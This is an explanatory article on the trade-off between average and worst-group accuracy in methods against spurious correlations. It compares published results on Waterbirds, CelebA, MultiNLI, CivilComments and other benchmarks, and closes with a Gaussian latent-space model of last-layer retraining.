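# Average accuracy versus worst-group accuracy in methods against spurious correlations

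## Spurious features, groups and worst-group accuracy

A classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples to assign each input, such as a photograph or an online comment, to one of a fixed set of classes. In most datasets, some property that has no part in defining a class still tends to occur with it. This is a spurious correlation, and a model can score well by relying on it. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) cites chest X-ray classifiers that relied on physical features of the scanner and failed at new hospitals, and hate speech detectors that relied on dialect and so raised false alarms at very uneven rates. Such models do well on average but badly on inputs where the property is misleading. Many methods correct this failure, but most of them lower average accuracy. How much they lower it depends on the data, the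 model, and which average is used.

### Waterbirds

The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The label is "waterbird" for seabirds and waterfowl (such as gulls, puffins and mallards) and "landbird" for all other species. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. In the validation and test sets, each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

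Bird type and background together make four groups. *Controllable Prompt Tuning For Balancing Group Distributional Robustness* (Phan, Wilson and Lei, 2024) lists their sizes as follows.

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 (73%) | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 (4%) | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 (1%) | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 (22%) | 133 | 642 |
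| All | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

The shape of the bird is a core feature because it defines the label. The background is a spurious feature (or spurious attribute) because it is correlated with the label in the training data but does not define it. A group consists of all examples that share one class label and one value of the spurious attribute. Landbirds on land and waterbirds on water are the majority groups, since the background usually matches the label. Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the minority groups.

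### Why ordinary training uses the background

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It looks for the model with the lowest average loss over all training examples, where the loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Sorted by group, that average is

average loss = Σ (n_g / n) × L_g,

where n_g is the number of examples in group g, n the number in the whole training set, and L_g the average loss within the group. Each group therefore counts in proportion to its size. Waterbirds on land carry a weight of 56/4,795, or 1.2%.

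Now take a rule that ignores the bird and predicts from the background alone. It gets all 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 majority images right and all 240 minority images wrong. Its average accuracy on the training set is 95%, and its accuracy on each minority group is 0%, which is worse than tossing a coin. Compare a rule that uses only the shape of the bird and is right 93% of the time in every group. Anyone who wanted to recognize birds would choose the second rule, yet on average accuracy it comes out two points behind. (On the test set, with its balanced backgrounds, the background rule would get exactly half the images right, which is why the choice of average matters so much.)

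A network can use both features at once. On land backgrounds the training set has 3,498 landbirds and 56 waterbirds, a ratio of 62 to 1. A model that weighs the evidence correctly for this training set will call a bird on land a waterbird only if the bird's appearance favours that answer by more than 62 to 1. Without the background, the threshold would be only about 3.3 to 1, the ratio of landbirds to waterbirds overall. For a landbird on water the threshold is 1,057 to 184, or 5.7 to 1, so one would expect the model to do worst on waterbirds on land. This can happen without any bug in the training, because on data with the same mix of groups, the model is right to rely on the background whenever the bird itself is hard to make out.

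Bell and colleagues review earlier work in which models relied on a spurious feature when it was simpler to learn than the intended one. The results of Sagawa and colleagues fit this pattern well. They trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, starting from weights already trained on other images. After one pass through the Waterbirds training set, its accuracy was 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group, so it behaved almost like the background rule. After 300 passes, its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. By then it classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but it had not learned a rule that carried over to new images of waterbirds on land.

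### The measure, the latent space and the trade-off curve

Worst-group accuracy (WGA) is the lowest group accuracy on the test set: WGA = min over g of Acc_g. The number of groups is the number of classes times the number of attribute values, so two classes and two attribute values give four groups. The worst group is usually a minority group, but LaBonte, Hill and colleagues point out in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* that this is not always so.

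Much of what follows concerns the inside of the network, and for that it helps to think of a classifier as two parts. The long first part turns an input x into a vector z, its embedding; a ResNet-50 produces 2,048 numbers per image. The space of these vectors is the latent space. The second part is a single linear layer, which computes one score per class,

score_k = w_k · z + b_k,

and the class with the highest score wins. With two classes only the difference between the scores matters, so the last linear layer amounts to a direction in latent space (w₁ − w₀) and a threshold along it, set by b₁ − b₀. If the chosen direction picks up the background as well as the bird, the prediction will shift with the background.

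A model is on the trade-off curve, or Pareto front, if no other model in the comparison is at least as good on both average and worst-group accuracy and better on one. In results that Phan and colleagues collect for a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, ERM has 97.1% average and 70.0% worst-group accuracy. GroupDRO, which trains on the loss of the currently worst group, has 93.2% and 86.7%. Last-layer retraining, which refits only the final linear layer on group-balanced data, has 94.2% and 92.9%. Last-layer retraining is better than GroupDRO on both measures, so GroupDRO is off the curve. ERM and last-layer retraining are both on it, and the choice between them depends on what the classifier is for. Adding a better method to the comparison can change the curve.

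### Four other benchmarks

CelebA is a dataset of celebrity portraits. The label is hair colour, blond or not, and the spurious attribute is gender. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) notes that over 94% of the blond training images show women. The smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

In MetaShift, the label is cat or dog and the spurious attribute is an indoor or outdoor setting. The minority groups in the original paper, *MetaShift* (2022), are outdoor cats and indoor dogs. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a version with 2,276 training images, 196 of them in the smallest group.

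CivilComments is a dataset of online comments labeled toxic or not toxic. The spurious attribute is whether a comment mentions one of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or Black. In the four-group version that LaBonte and colleagues use, the smallest group is the 12,731 toxic comments that mention none of these identities.

Each example in MultiNLI is a pair of sentences, labeled by whether the second contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. The spurious attribute is whether the second sentence contains a negation word (*nobody*, *no*, *never* or *nothing*). The smallest of the six groups, in which the second sentence follows from the first and contains a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs.

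The same dataset name can refer to different versions. Yang and colleagues keep the eight identities in CivilComments separate, and their smallest group has 1,003 comments. Phan and colleagues and *HSFM* (2026) use a second version of MetaShift, in which the training images show cats on sofas or beds and dogs with benches or bikes, and the test images show both animals with shelves, a setting absent from training. ERM's worst-group accuracy on MetaShift is 82.1% in the results of Yang and colleagues and 62.1% in those of Phan and colleagues, so a MetaShift figure is hard to interpret without knowing which version it comes from.

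The datasets also contain label errors. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for steering image representations, left out MetaShift after checking the cat and dog images and finding many with the wrong animal or object. LaBonte and colleagues mention known label errors in Waterbirds but keep them, as is customary. Small test groups add further noise. CelebA's test set has 180 blond men, so when they are the worst group, a single photograph changes worst-group accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

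A more basic doubt is whether all five datasets measure the same thing. To test this, Bell and colleagues compared a model trained with extra weight on small groups with an ERM model. They divided the probability that the first model gives to the true labels of the worst test group by the probability that the second gives to them. Their statistic K is the logarithm of this ratio. A high K means that the task is hard because of the spurious correlation.

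| Dataset | K | Spread of worst-group accuracy across methods (standard deviation, points) |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 13.90 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 5.31 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 8.06 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 2.95 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.89 |

On this evidence, CelebA and Waterbirds are the best tests of the problem. Methods score close together on MetaShift, so a lead of a point or two there is weak evidence that one method is better. Scores differ widely on MultiNLI, but a valid benchmark should agree more with benchmarks whose K is close to its own, and Bell and colleagues found that MultiNLI does not. They also found that rankings transfer poorly between benchmarks. Last-layer retraining, the best method on Waterbirds, came second to last on NICO++, another image benchmark.

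Part of the reason may be that the datasets mix several problems. Waterbirds has 3.3 landbirds for every waterbird, CelebA has 5.7 non-blond faces for every blond one, and CivilComments has 7.9 non-toxic comments for every toxic one. A method can therefore do better on these datasets by correcting for rare classes, without addressing the spurious feature. MultiNLI, by contrast, has three classes of equal size.

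### Where methods intervene, and what labels they need

Methods can change the training data and the loss, the representation, or the decision rule applied after training. Methods of the first kind train the network as usual but sample small groups more often or give them more weight in the loss, as GroupDRO does. Methods of the second kind change the embedding so that it carries less of the spurious feature. *NeuronTune* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025), for example, finds embedding dimensions that are more active on misclassified examples of a class than on correctly classified ones, sets those dimensions to zero and then refits the last layer. Methods of the third kind leave the trained network alone and change how its scores become a prediction, for example by moving the threshold between two classes. Yang and colleagues rebalanced either the training of the embedding or the training of the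 last layer. On datasets where spurious correlation is the main problem, rebalancing the last layer changed worst-group accuracy by +8.1 relative to ERM, and rebalancing the embedding changed it by −0.3. This suggests that the embedding from ordinary training already contains the core features, and that the last layer puts too much weight on the wrong ones.

Methods also differ in how much group information they need. A group label records which group an example belongs to. Supplying these labels is expensive for a large dataset and impossible when nobody knows what the spurious feature is. GroupDRO and other methods that reweight or resample by group need them for the whole training set. *Just Train Twice* (2021) does not need them for training. It trains a first model briefly, then trains a second model with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong, which stand in for the minority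 groups. It still needs group labels in the validation set to choose how long to train the first model and how much extra weight to use. Last-layer retraining usually needs them there too, and relies on them more heavily because it fits the final layer on those labelled examples. ERM and *NeuronTune* need no group labels for training or validation. Computing worst-group accuracy requires group labels in the test set for every method.

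Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* why it is hard to choose a good model without group labels for the validation set. A validation set split off at random from the training data contains the same spurious correlation, so a model that exploits it scores well there too. Also, when a network begins to get minority examples right, its accuracy on majority examples can drop temporarily, so stopping at the best average accuracy means stopping before the improvement. On Waterbirds, they tuned *Just Train Twice* and two other methods by average validation accuracy, and the resulting models had worst-group accuracy no better than that of ERM.

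Stopping training when accuracy on the worst class is highest, which requires only the ordinary class labels, is a partial remedy. Yang and colleagues compared stopping rules that use no group labels on six datasets. Stopping at the highest average accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below the best available, averaged across the datasets, and 18.6 points below it on CelebA. Stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy reduced these shortfalls to 1.8 and 5.0 points.

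## Which average is meant, and how much of it methods lose

Papers on spurious correlations report an "average accuracy" next to worst-group accuracy, but they do not all compute it in the same way. There are three versions, each a weighted average of the same group accuracies,

average = Σ w_g × Acc_g,

where the weights w_g add up to 1. The training-weighted average uses each group's share of the training data as its weight. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, use this version because it estimates accuracy on new data with the same mix of groups as the training data. The raw test average is the share of test examples that the model classifies correctly, so its weights are the group shares in the test set. The group mean gives every group the same weight.

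On Waterbirds, the two minority groups together have 5% of the weight in the first average and half in the other two. The following example applies the real group sizes to two models with invented group accuracies (in percent).

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 99 | 94 |
| Landbird on water | 75 | 92 |
| Waterbird on land | 65 | 90 |
| Waterbird on water | 95 | 92 |
| Training-weighted average | 96.8 | 93.4 |
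| Raw test average | 85.4 | 92.6 |
| Group mean | 83.5 | 92.0 |

Model A scores 3.4 points higher than Model B on the first average and 7.1 and 8.5 points lower on the other two. Model B's 25-point lead on waterbirds on land adds only 0.3 points to its training-weighted average, because that group has only 1.2% of the weight. Its 5-point deficit on landbirds on land lowers the same average by 3.6 points.

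The same reversal occurs with real models. Phan and colleagues used their method to train models on CelebA with two sets of weights on the group losses. With equal weights, the training-weighted average was 93.1% and the group mean was 92.7%. With double weight on blond women, the training-weighted average fell to 92.0% and the group mean rose to 93.3%.

Which average is right depends on where the classifier will be used. Model A makes fewer mistakes if new images have the same mix of groups as the training data, while model B makes fewer if bird and background are unrelated. With class proportions held at the training level, the two models are equally accurate when about 19% of the images show a bird on the "wrong" background. Yang and colleagues define a spurious correlation as one that holds in the training data and is absent from the test data. Under that definition, the training-weighted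 average measures accuracy on a mix of groups that does not occur in the test data.

### The loss under training weights

Phan and colleagues use the training-weighted average in their main comparison. The table below lists results for ERM and eight of the methods in that comparison. The rate columns show the average accuracy lost, relative to ERM, divided by the worst-group accuracy gained.

| Method | Waterbirds: average | Worst | Rate | CelebA: average | Worst | Rate |
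|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.1 | 70.0 | – | 94.8 | 45.0 | – |
| Reweighting groups by size | 95.1 | 88.0 | 0.11 | 92.9 | 83.3 | 0.05 |
| Subsampling the majority groups | 89.2 | 86.9 | 0.47 | 91.3 | 86.1 | 0.09 |
| GroupDRO | 93.2 | 86.7 | 0.23 | 92.9 | 86.3 | 0.05 |
| Just Train Twice | 93.3 | 86.7 | 0.23 | 88.0 | 81.1 | 0.19 |
| Learning from Failure | 91.2 | 78.0 | 0.74 | 85.1 | 77.2 | 0.30 |
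| Progressive data expansion | 92.4 | 90.3 | 0.23 | 92.0 | 91.0 | 0.06 |
| Last-layer retraining | 94.2 | 92.9 | 0.13 | 91.3 | 88.3 | 0.08 |
| Controllable Prompt Tuning | 96.3 | 93.5 | 0.03 | 93.2 | 92.0 | 0.03 |

(Learning from Failure trains a second model with more weight on examples that a deliberately biased first model finds hard. Progressive data expansion starts from a small group-balanced set and adds the rest of the data in steps. Controllable Prompt Tuning is the method of Phan and colleagues themselves.)

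The full comparison has 16 methods besides ERM on Waterbirds and 15 on CelebA, and all of them have a lower average accuracy than ERM. The median loss is 3.9 points on Waterbirds and 3.5 on CelebA. The median rate is 0.23 on Waterbirds and 0.08 on CelebA. The losses are about the same, and the rate is lower on CelebA because ERM starts from a much lower worst-group accuracy there.

A rate of 0.23 means that a method loses 0.23 points of average accuracy for each point of worst-group accuracy it gains, which can still add many mistakes when the worst group is rare. Among 1,000 new images with the training mix of Waterbirds, about 12 show waterbirds on land. GroupDRO classifies roughly two more of these correctly than ERM does, but makes 39 more mistakes overall. Anyone who accepts this trade must care about the rare group for its own sake or expect it to become less rare.

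Controllable Prompt Tuning's low rate is not directly comparable with most of the other rows, because the method runs on a vision transformer and those rows come from a ResNet-50. Its rates are still low, at 0.04 and 0.07, when measured against an ERM model with the same transformer and the same few trainable parameters. For a ResNet-50 version on Waterbirds, Phan and colleagues list an average of 90.9% and a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%. An average can't be lower than the lowest group's accuracy, so at least one of these numbers is wrong.

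The pretrained network matters too. In a second comparison, Phan and colleagues collect Waterbirds results for CLIP, a model pretrained on pairs of images and captions. With CLIP's ResNet-50, GroupDRO's average accuracy is 10.2 points lower than ERM's and its worst-group accuracy is 19.3 points higher, a loss of 0.53 points of average accuracy per point of worst-group gain. With CLIP's much larger vision transformer, the loss is 2.7 points and the gain 32.7, a rate of 0.08. A better starting representation seems to greatly reduce this rate for the same training objective, although these results come from different papers and may differ in other ways.

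All of these rates are averages over the whole change from ERM, and the last few points of worst-group accuracy come with a larger loss of average accuracy per point. Phan and colleagues trained their method on the larger CLIP model with two settings, one that favours the majority groups (97.0% average, 90.2% worst) and one that treats all groups alike (95.6% and 91.9%). Moving from the first to the second lost 1.4 points of average accuracy and gained 1.7 points on the worst group, or about 0.8 points lost per point gained. On the CLIP ResNet-50, the same move lost 1.5 points and gained 1.4. A method's overall rate relative to ERM can therefore be low even when the rate for its last gains is high.

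### Tables in which nothing is lost

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports very different results on Waterbirds. In its comparison, ERM has an average accuracy of 84.1% and a worst-group accuracy of 69.1%, and all 19 other methods are better on both. GroupDRO has 88.8% and 78.6%, and last-layer retraining has 92.3% and 91.0%. From this table alone, one would conclude that there is no trade-off on Waterbirds.

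ERM's worst-group accuracy is almost the same as in the first table, so the 13-point difference in its average probably comes from the weights. I infer from the arithmetic that the 84.1% is a raw test average, and I see no other reading that fits as well. A model with accuracies of 99% and 94% on the majority groups and 71% and 69% on the minority groups would have a raw test average of 84.2% and a training-weighted average of 96.5%. For 84.1% to be a training-weighted average, in which the minority groups have only 5% of the weight, the model would have to misclassify about 15% of the majority images, and ERM models on Waterbirds do far better than that. The figure is probably not the group mean either, because Park and colleagues take their ERM figures from Yang and colleagues, who treat accuracy on group-balanced data as a separate metric.

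CelebA is a useful check because its training and test sets have nearly the same mix of groups (blond men are 0.9% of each). If the weights explain why the two tables differ on Waterbirds, the tables should agree on CelebA, and they do. ERM's average is 94.8% in one and 95.1% in the other, and the trade-off reappears in Park and colleagues' table, where 17 of the 19 other methods have a lower average than ERM.

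Mixing sources within one table can even change whether a method appears to lose or gain average accuracy. Both tables list an average of 92.4% on Waterbirds for progressive data expansion, taken from the paper that introduced the method. That is 4.7 points below the ERM average of 97.1% in one table and 8.3 points above the ERM average of 84.1% in the other.

The choice of average does not fully explain why reported losses differ, because the loss itself also varies between datasets. On MultiNLI, Park and colleagues report 80.9% average and 66.8% worst-group accuracy for ERM, against 81.1% and 76.0% for GroupDRO, a worst-group gain of 9.2 points with no loss in average accuracy. On CivilComments, GroupDRO gains 6.9 points in worst-group accuracy but loses 3.6 points in average accuracy.

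### Comparisons from 2026

More recent methods lose less average accuracy on Waterbirds, but they still lose some. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHORD, which refits the last layer without group labels and uses several other pretrained networks to help find minority examples. The paper reports "mean accuracy" without a formula, but on Waterbirds this must be the training-weighted average, because the ERM result is too high for the other two averages. ERM has a mean accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.6%. Even if the worst group were one of the smallest, with 11% of the test images, and accuracy on all other groups were perfect, the raw test average could not exceed 97.0% and the group mean could not exceed 93.2%.

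| Dataset | ERM: average | Worst | CHORD: average | Worst | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 | 72.6 | 95.5 | 93.1 | 0.09 |
| CelebA | 95.6 | 47.2 | 90.8 | 89.1 | 0.12 |
| MultiNLI | 82.1 | 68.1 | 81.4 | 75.3 | 0.10 |
| CivilComments | 92.3 | 57.1 | 88.2 | 80.5 | 0.18 |
| CheXpert | 89.8 | 31.2 | 81.6 | 71.4 | 0.20 |

CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, has the largest loss of average accuracy in the table. GroupDRO reaches 78.9% average and 74.5% worst-group accuracy there. Its average is 2.7 points lower than CHORD's and its worst-group accuracy 3.1 points higher, so here too the last gains on the worst group come with a sizable loss in average accuracy. On two datasets of emotional speech, by contrast, CHORD raised worst-group accuracy by 7.4 and 4.5 points while the average stayed level or rose slightly.

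In *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) report 93.1% average and 90.8% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for their method, and 92.3% and 91.8% on CelebA. They copy most of the competing results from the original papers and do not define the average, so small differences in average accuracy mean little. The figures for ERM and GroupDRO (average first, then worst group) show how much such comparisons can differ.

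| Comparison | ERM, Waterbirds | GroupDRO, Waterbirds | ERM, CelebA | GroupDRO, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | 97.1 / 70.0 | 93.2 / 86.7 | 94.8 / 45.0 | 92.9 / 86.3 |
| Park and colleagues | 84.1 / 69.1 | 88.8 / 78.6 | 95.1 / 62.6 | 91.4 / 89.0 |
| Joshi and colleagues | 97.8 / 80.1 | 94.3 / 85.7 | 83.4 / 78.7 | 91.4 / 89.4 |
| Li and colleagues | 97.3 / 72.6 | 93.5 / 91.4 | 95.6 / 47.2 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
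| Zhao and colleagues | – | 90.2 / 86.5 | – | 93.1 / 88.3 |

### Choosing the model by its worst group

ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA ranges from 45.0% to 78.7% in this table. A likely reason is how researchers choose among trained models. Learning rate, regularization and when training stops all affect the balance between groups, and most papers pick the settings or the saved copy of the model (the checkpoint) with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The weights cannot explain the range, since they don't affect the accuracy of a single group.

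Joshi and colleagues tuned every method, including ERM, for worst-group accuracy. They drew 16 random combinations of settings for each method, kept the three with the best validation worst-group accuracy, reran each with three random seeds and reported the best result. On CelebA, their ERM model's worst-group accuracy is 33.7 points higher than in Phan and colleagues' table, and its average accuracy is 11.4 points lower. All eight other methods beat this ERM model on both measures. But the choice of settings had already traded some of ERM's average accuracy for worst-group accuracy, so this result doesn't show that the other methods avoid a trade-off.

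The groups' relative accuracy also changes within a single training run. When Phan and colleagues trained GroupDRO on Waterbirds, minority-group accuracy peaked early at about 91%, while majority-group accuracy was still about 90.5%. By the time the majority group had converged, minority-group accuracy had dropped to 88%. Selecting by validation worst-group accuracy gave the converged checkpoint, so this selection rule does not always yield the checkpoint with the highest minority-group accuracy.

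A fair comparison would show several checkpoints or settings per method, so that readers could compare averages at equal worst-group accuracy. When a paper reports only one, it helps to know how it was chosen. Zhao and colleagues select by validation worst-group accuracy even though their method trains without group labels, whereas Li and colleagues always use CHORD's last checkpoint. Joshi and colleagues found that the worst settings within the recommended ranges reached at most 30% of the worst-group accuracy that the best settings reached.

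### Noise in the worst group

A standard error shows how much noise a small test group adds to worst-group accuracy. For a group of n examples with true accuracy p, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

At 90% accuracy, the standard error for the 180 blond men in CelebA's test set is 2.2 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 4.4 points in each direction. On Waterbirds, with 642 images in each of the smallest test groups, the standard error is 1.2 points. For average accuracy over all 19,962 CelebA test images, it is 0.2 points. A two-point loss of average accuracy on CelebA is therefore well established, while a two-point gain in worst-group accuracy may be due to chance.

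The "±" figures in most tables do not include this uncertainty. They give the spread between training runs with different random seeds, all tested on the same images. Zhao and colleagues report 91.80 ± 0.27 on CelebA, which they count as a 0.70-point improvement over the best earlier method without group labels. If blond men are the worst group, 0.70 points is a little more than one photograph. Comparing two methods on the same images cancels some of the noise, because both tend to fail on the same difficult ones, but a difference of one photograph would still not be convincing.

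Taking the minimum also biases the estimate downward. When several groups have similar true accuracies, the lowest measured value tends to be one that fell below its true value by chance. The bias grows with the number of groups and shrinks as the groups get larger.

### More groups and more classes

Joshi and colleagues compared datasets with 4, 8 and 16 groups. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy, averaged over methods, was at most about 5 points with 4 groups, nearly 10 with 8, and 18 with 16. They attribute the growth mainly to the difficulty of finding settings that suit many small groups at once, but chance probably contributes as well. Their 16-group dataset, SpuCoSun, has 12 minority groups and about 250 test images per group. If all 12 had a true accuracy of 70%, the lowest measured accuracy would be around 65% on average. This 5-point shortfall is a sizeable part of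 the 18-point gap, though far from all of it.

Joshi and colleagues also found that average accuracy is harder to keep when there are more classes. They compared UrbanCars, which has two classes, with SpuCoAnimals, which has four (landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs). Both have eight groups. Across methods, the correlation between average and worst-group accuracy was close to zero on UrbanCars and strongly negative on SpuCoAnimals. They attribute this to most methods repeating minority examples many times during training, so that the model learns the core features largely from those few examples. With more classes the task is harder, so it matters more whether those examples are typical of their class or outliers.

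The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. On SpuCoAnimals, Just Train Twice has by far the highest average accuracy of the eight methods (83.6%) and the lowest worst-group accuracy (57.4%), but among the other seven the two accuracies tend to rise together. Six of the eight methods also have a higher average than ERM, whose settings were again those with the best worst-group accuracy. SpuCoSun, which also has four classes, fits the explanation better. There, ERM has an average accuracy of 96.0% and a worst-group accuracy of 29.3%, while progressive data expansion has 77.7% and 67.6%, so it loses 0.48 points of average accuracy for each point of worst-group accuracy it gains. On UrbanCars it loses only 0.15. But SpuCoSun also has twice as many groups as UrbanCars and a stronger spurious correlation, with 98.5% of each class in the majority group. Joshi and colleagues say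 that a controlled experiment is impossible, because changing the number of classes changes other properties of the data too.

### Other metrics that move with worst-group accuracy

Yang and colleagues plotted worst-group accuracy against other metrics for many trained models. Accuracy on group-balanced data, which equals the group mean, rose linearly with worst-group accuracy. This is partly arithmetic, since with four groups the worst one has a weight of one quarter in the group mean. The training-weighted average, by contrast, usually falls as worst-group accuracy rises. This difference between the two averages helps explain why some papers report that average and worst-group accuracy improve together, while others report a trade-off.

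Worst-case precision fell linearly as worst-group accuracy rose. The precision of a class is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct, and worst-case precision is the lowest precision of any class. Group accuracy measures only the share of a group's members that the model classifies correctly, so it does not directly penalize false alarms for a rare class. If 150 of 1,000 faces are blond, a model that finds 80% of them and calls 2% of the other faces blond has a precision of 120/137, or 88%, for the blond class. A model that finds 92% of them and calls 8% of the others blond has a precision of only 138/206, or 67%, although its lower class accuracy is 92% rather than 80%. Yang and colleagues consider this alarming for medical diagnosis, where a model with high worst-group accuracy could still flag many healthy patients for further tests.

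## Core and spurious directions in the latent space

Published results show how much average accuracy different methods lose, but they come from too many different networks and settings to show why. A simple geometric model of the latent space offers a possible explanation, and its predictions are easy to compute. *Theoretical Guarantees of Data Augmented Last Layer Retraining Methods* (Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar, 2024) uses this model to compare ways of retraining a classifier's last layer.

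### Four groups as a parallelogram

In the model, the embeddings of each group have a normal (Gaussian) distribution. The four distributions have different centres but the same covariance matrix V, which describes how far the embeddings spread in each direction. Welfert and colleagues assume that the difference between the waterbird centre and the landbird centre, Δ_core, is the same on water as on land. The difference between the water centre and the land centre, Δ_spur, is therefore the same for both types of bird. The four centres are then the corners of a parallelogram whose sides are Δ_core and Δ_spur, the core and spurious directions.

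| Group | Position of its centre, from the middle of the parallelogram |
|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | +½Δ_core + ½Δ_spur |
| Waterbird on land | +½Δ_core − ½Δ_spur |
| Landbird on water | −½Δ_core + ½Δ_spur |
| Landbird on land | −½Δ_core − ½Δ_spur |

The majority groups lie at the ends of one diagonal and the minority groups at the ends of the other.

A linear last layer with weights w gives each embedding z the score w·z + b and answers "waterbird" if the score is above a threshold. Within a group, the scores also have a normal distribution, with standard deviation √(wᵀVw). Suppose the decision boundary passes through the middle of the parallelogram. The average waterbird on water then scores ½w·Δ_core + ½w·Δ_spur above the threshold, and the average waterbird on land scores ½w·Δ_core − ½w·Δ_spur above it. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a core signal C and a spurious signal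 S:

C = w·Δ_core / (2√(wᵀVw)),  S = w·Δ_spur / (2√(wᵀVw)).

The group accuracies are

majority accuracy = Φ(C + S),  minority accuracy = Φ(C − S),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For example, Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84.1% and Φ(2) is 97.7%. The landbird groups give the same two formulas by symmetry. Any spurious signal that helps the majority groups hurts the minority groups by the same number of standard deviations, because a linear layer has only one set of weights for all images.

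Park and colleagues derive a matching formula for the error on the worst group:

worst-group error = Φ(½ cor(w, Δ_spur) ‖Δ_spur‖ − ½ cor(w, Δ_core) ‖Δ_core‖).

Here ‖Δ‖ is the length of a difference between group means, and cor measures how closely the last layer's weights align with it. The two products equal 2S and 2C, so the error is Φ(S − C), which is one minus the minority accuracy above. If S is negative, the majority groups are the worst ones, and the sign of the spurious term flips. Park and colleagues derive the formula for training data in which the minority groups are almost absent, but it holds for any weights whose boundary passes through the middle. Group sizes affect the error only through the weights that training produces.

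The embedding sets the lengths and the last layer sets the alignments, so the decomposition separates their effects. Park and colleagues built SCER, a training method that penalizes the spurious term and rewards the core term. In their plots, worst-group accuracy falls as the spurious term grows and rises with the core term, as the formula predicts.

### The weights that training chooses

Welfert and colleagues worked out which weights minimize the squared difference between score and label when data are unlimited. They assume that the two classes are equally common and that the two minority groups are equally common. Let p be the share of all examples that belong to the minority groups. The best weights for ordinary training (ERM) are

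w = ¼ (V + p(1 − p) Δ_spur Δ_spurᵀ + ¼ D Dᵀ)⁻¹ D,  with D = Δ_core + (1 − 2p) Δ_spur,

and the best weights for training on balanced groups are

w = ¼ (V + ¼ Δ_spur Δ_spurᵀ + ¼ Δ_core Δ_coreᵀ)⁻¹ Δ_core.

The vector D is the average latent vector of waterbirds minus that of landbirds. Let p be the share of waterbirds on water and of landbirds on land. When p is 95%, D contains 90% of the difference between water and land, so ERM starts from a direction that includes the background. When the groups are balanced, p is ½ and D no longer contains the background difference.

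"Balanced" training can mean subsampling the larger groups or reweighting the loss. Welfert and colleagues prove that with unlimited data the two methods have the same solution, for any distribution and any loss, because a weight inversely proportional to a group's share cancels that share. With limited data their solutions can differ.

The formulas become simpler if the core and spurious directions are orthogonal once the latent space is rescaled so that the noise is equally large in every direction. In this rescaled space, a vector v has length ‖v‖ = √(vᵀV⁻¹v), and the two directions are orthogonal if Δ_coreᵀV⁻¹Δ_spur = 0. Rescaling can change angles a lot. In a dataset that Welfert and colleagues simulated, the two difference vectors are 45 degrees from parallel before rescaling and orthogonal after it.

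For orthogonal directions, the balanced weights are proportional to V⁻¹Δ_core and ignore the spurious direction. The ERM weights are proportional to

V⁻¹(Δ_core + c Δ_spur),  with c = (1 − 2p) / (1 + p(1 − p)‖Δ_spur‖²).

The number c is zero only when the groups are balanced. This leads to the main theorem of Welfert and colleagues, which states that ERM has a larger worst-group error than balanced training whenever the minority groups make up less than half of the data. The error of balanced training is Φ(−‖Δ_core‖/2). They prove the theorem by showing that ERM's worst-group error falls steadily as the minority share grows and reaches the balanced error when the shares are equal. As the minority groups disappear, c approaches 1 and the weights approach V⁻¹(Δ_core + Δ_spur). Park and colleagues obtain the same limit for the cross-entropy loss, which most classifiers use.

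### A worked example

The theorem covers only the worst group. To work out average accuracy, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the core and spurious directions are orthogonal, and each class mean lies 1.5 from the boundary along both. Let 95% of the images belong to the majority groups. Weights at an angle θ from the core direction then give C = 1.5 cos θ and S = 1.5 sin θ.

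| Angle of the weights | Majority | Minority | Average (95% majority) | Group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (core direction only) | 93.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| 10° | 95.9 | 88.8 | 95.5 | 92.4 |
| 27° (highest average) | 97.8 | 74.4 | 96.6 | 86.1 |
| 32° (ERM with squared loss) | 98.1 | 68.0 | 96.6 | 83.1 |
| 45° (limit of ERM as minorities vanish) | 98.3 | 50.0 | 95.9 | 74.2 |

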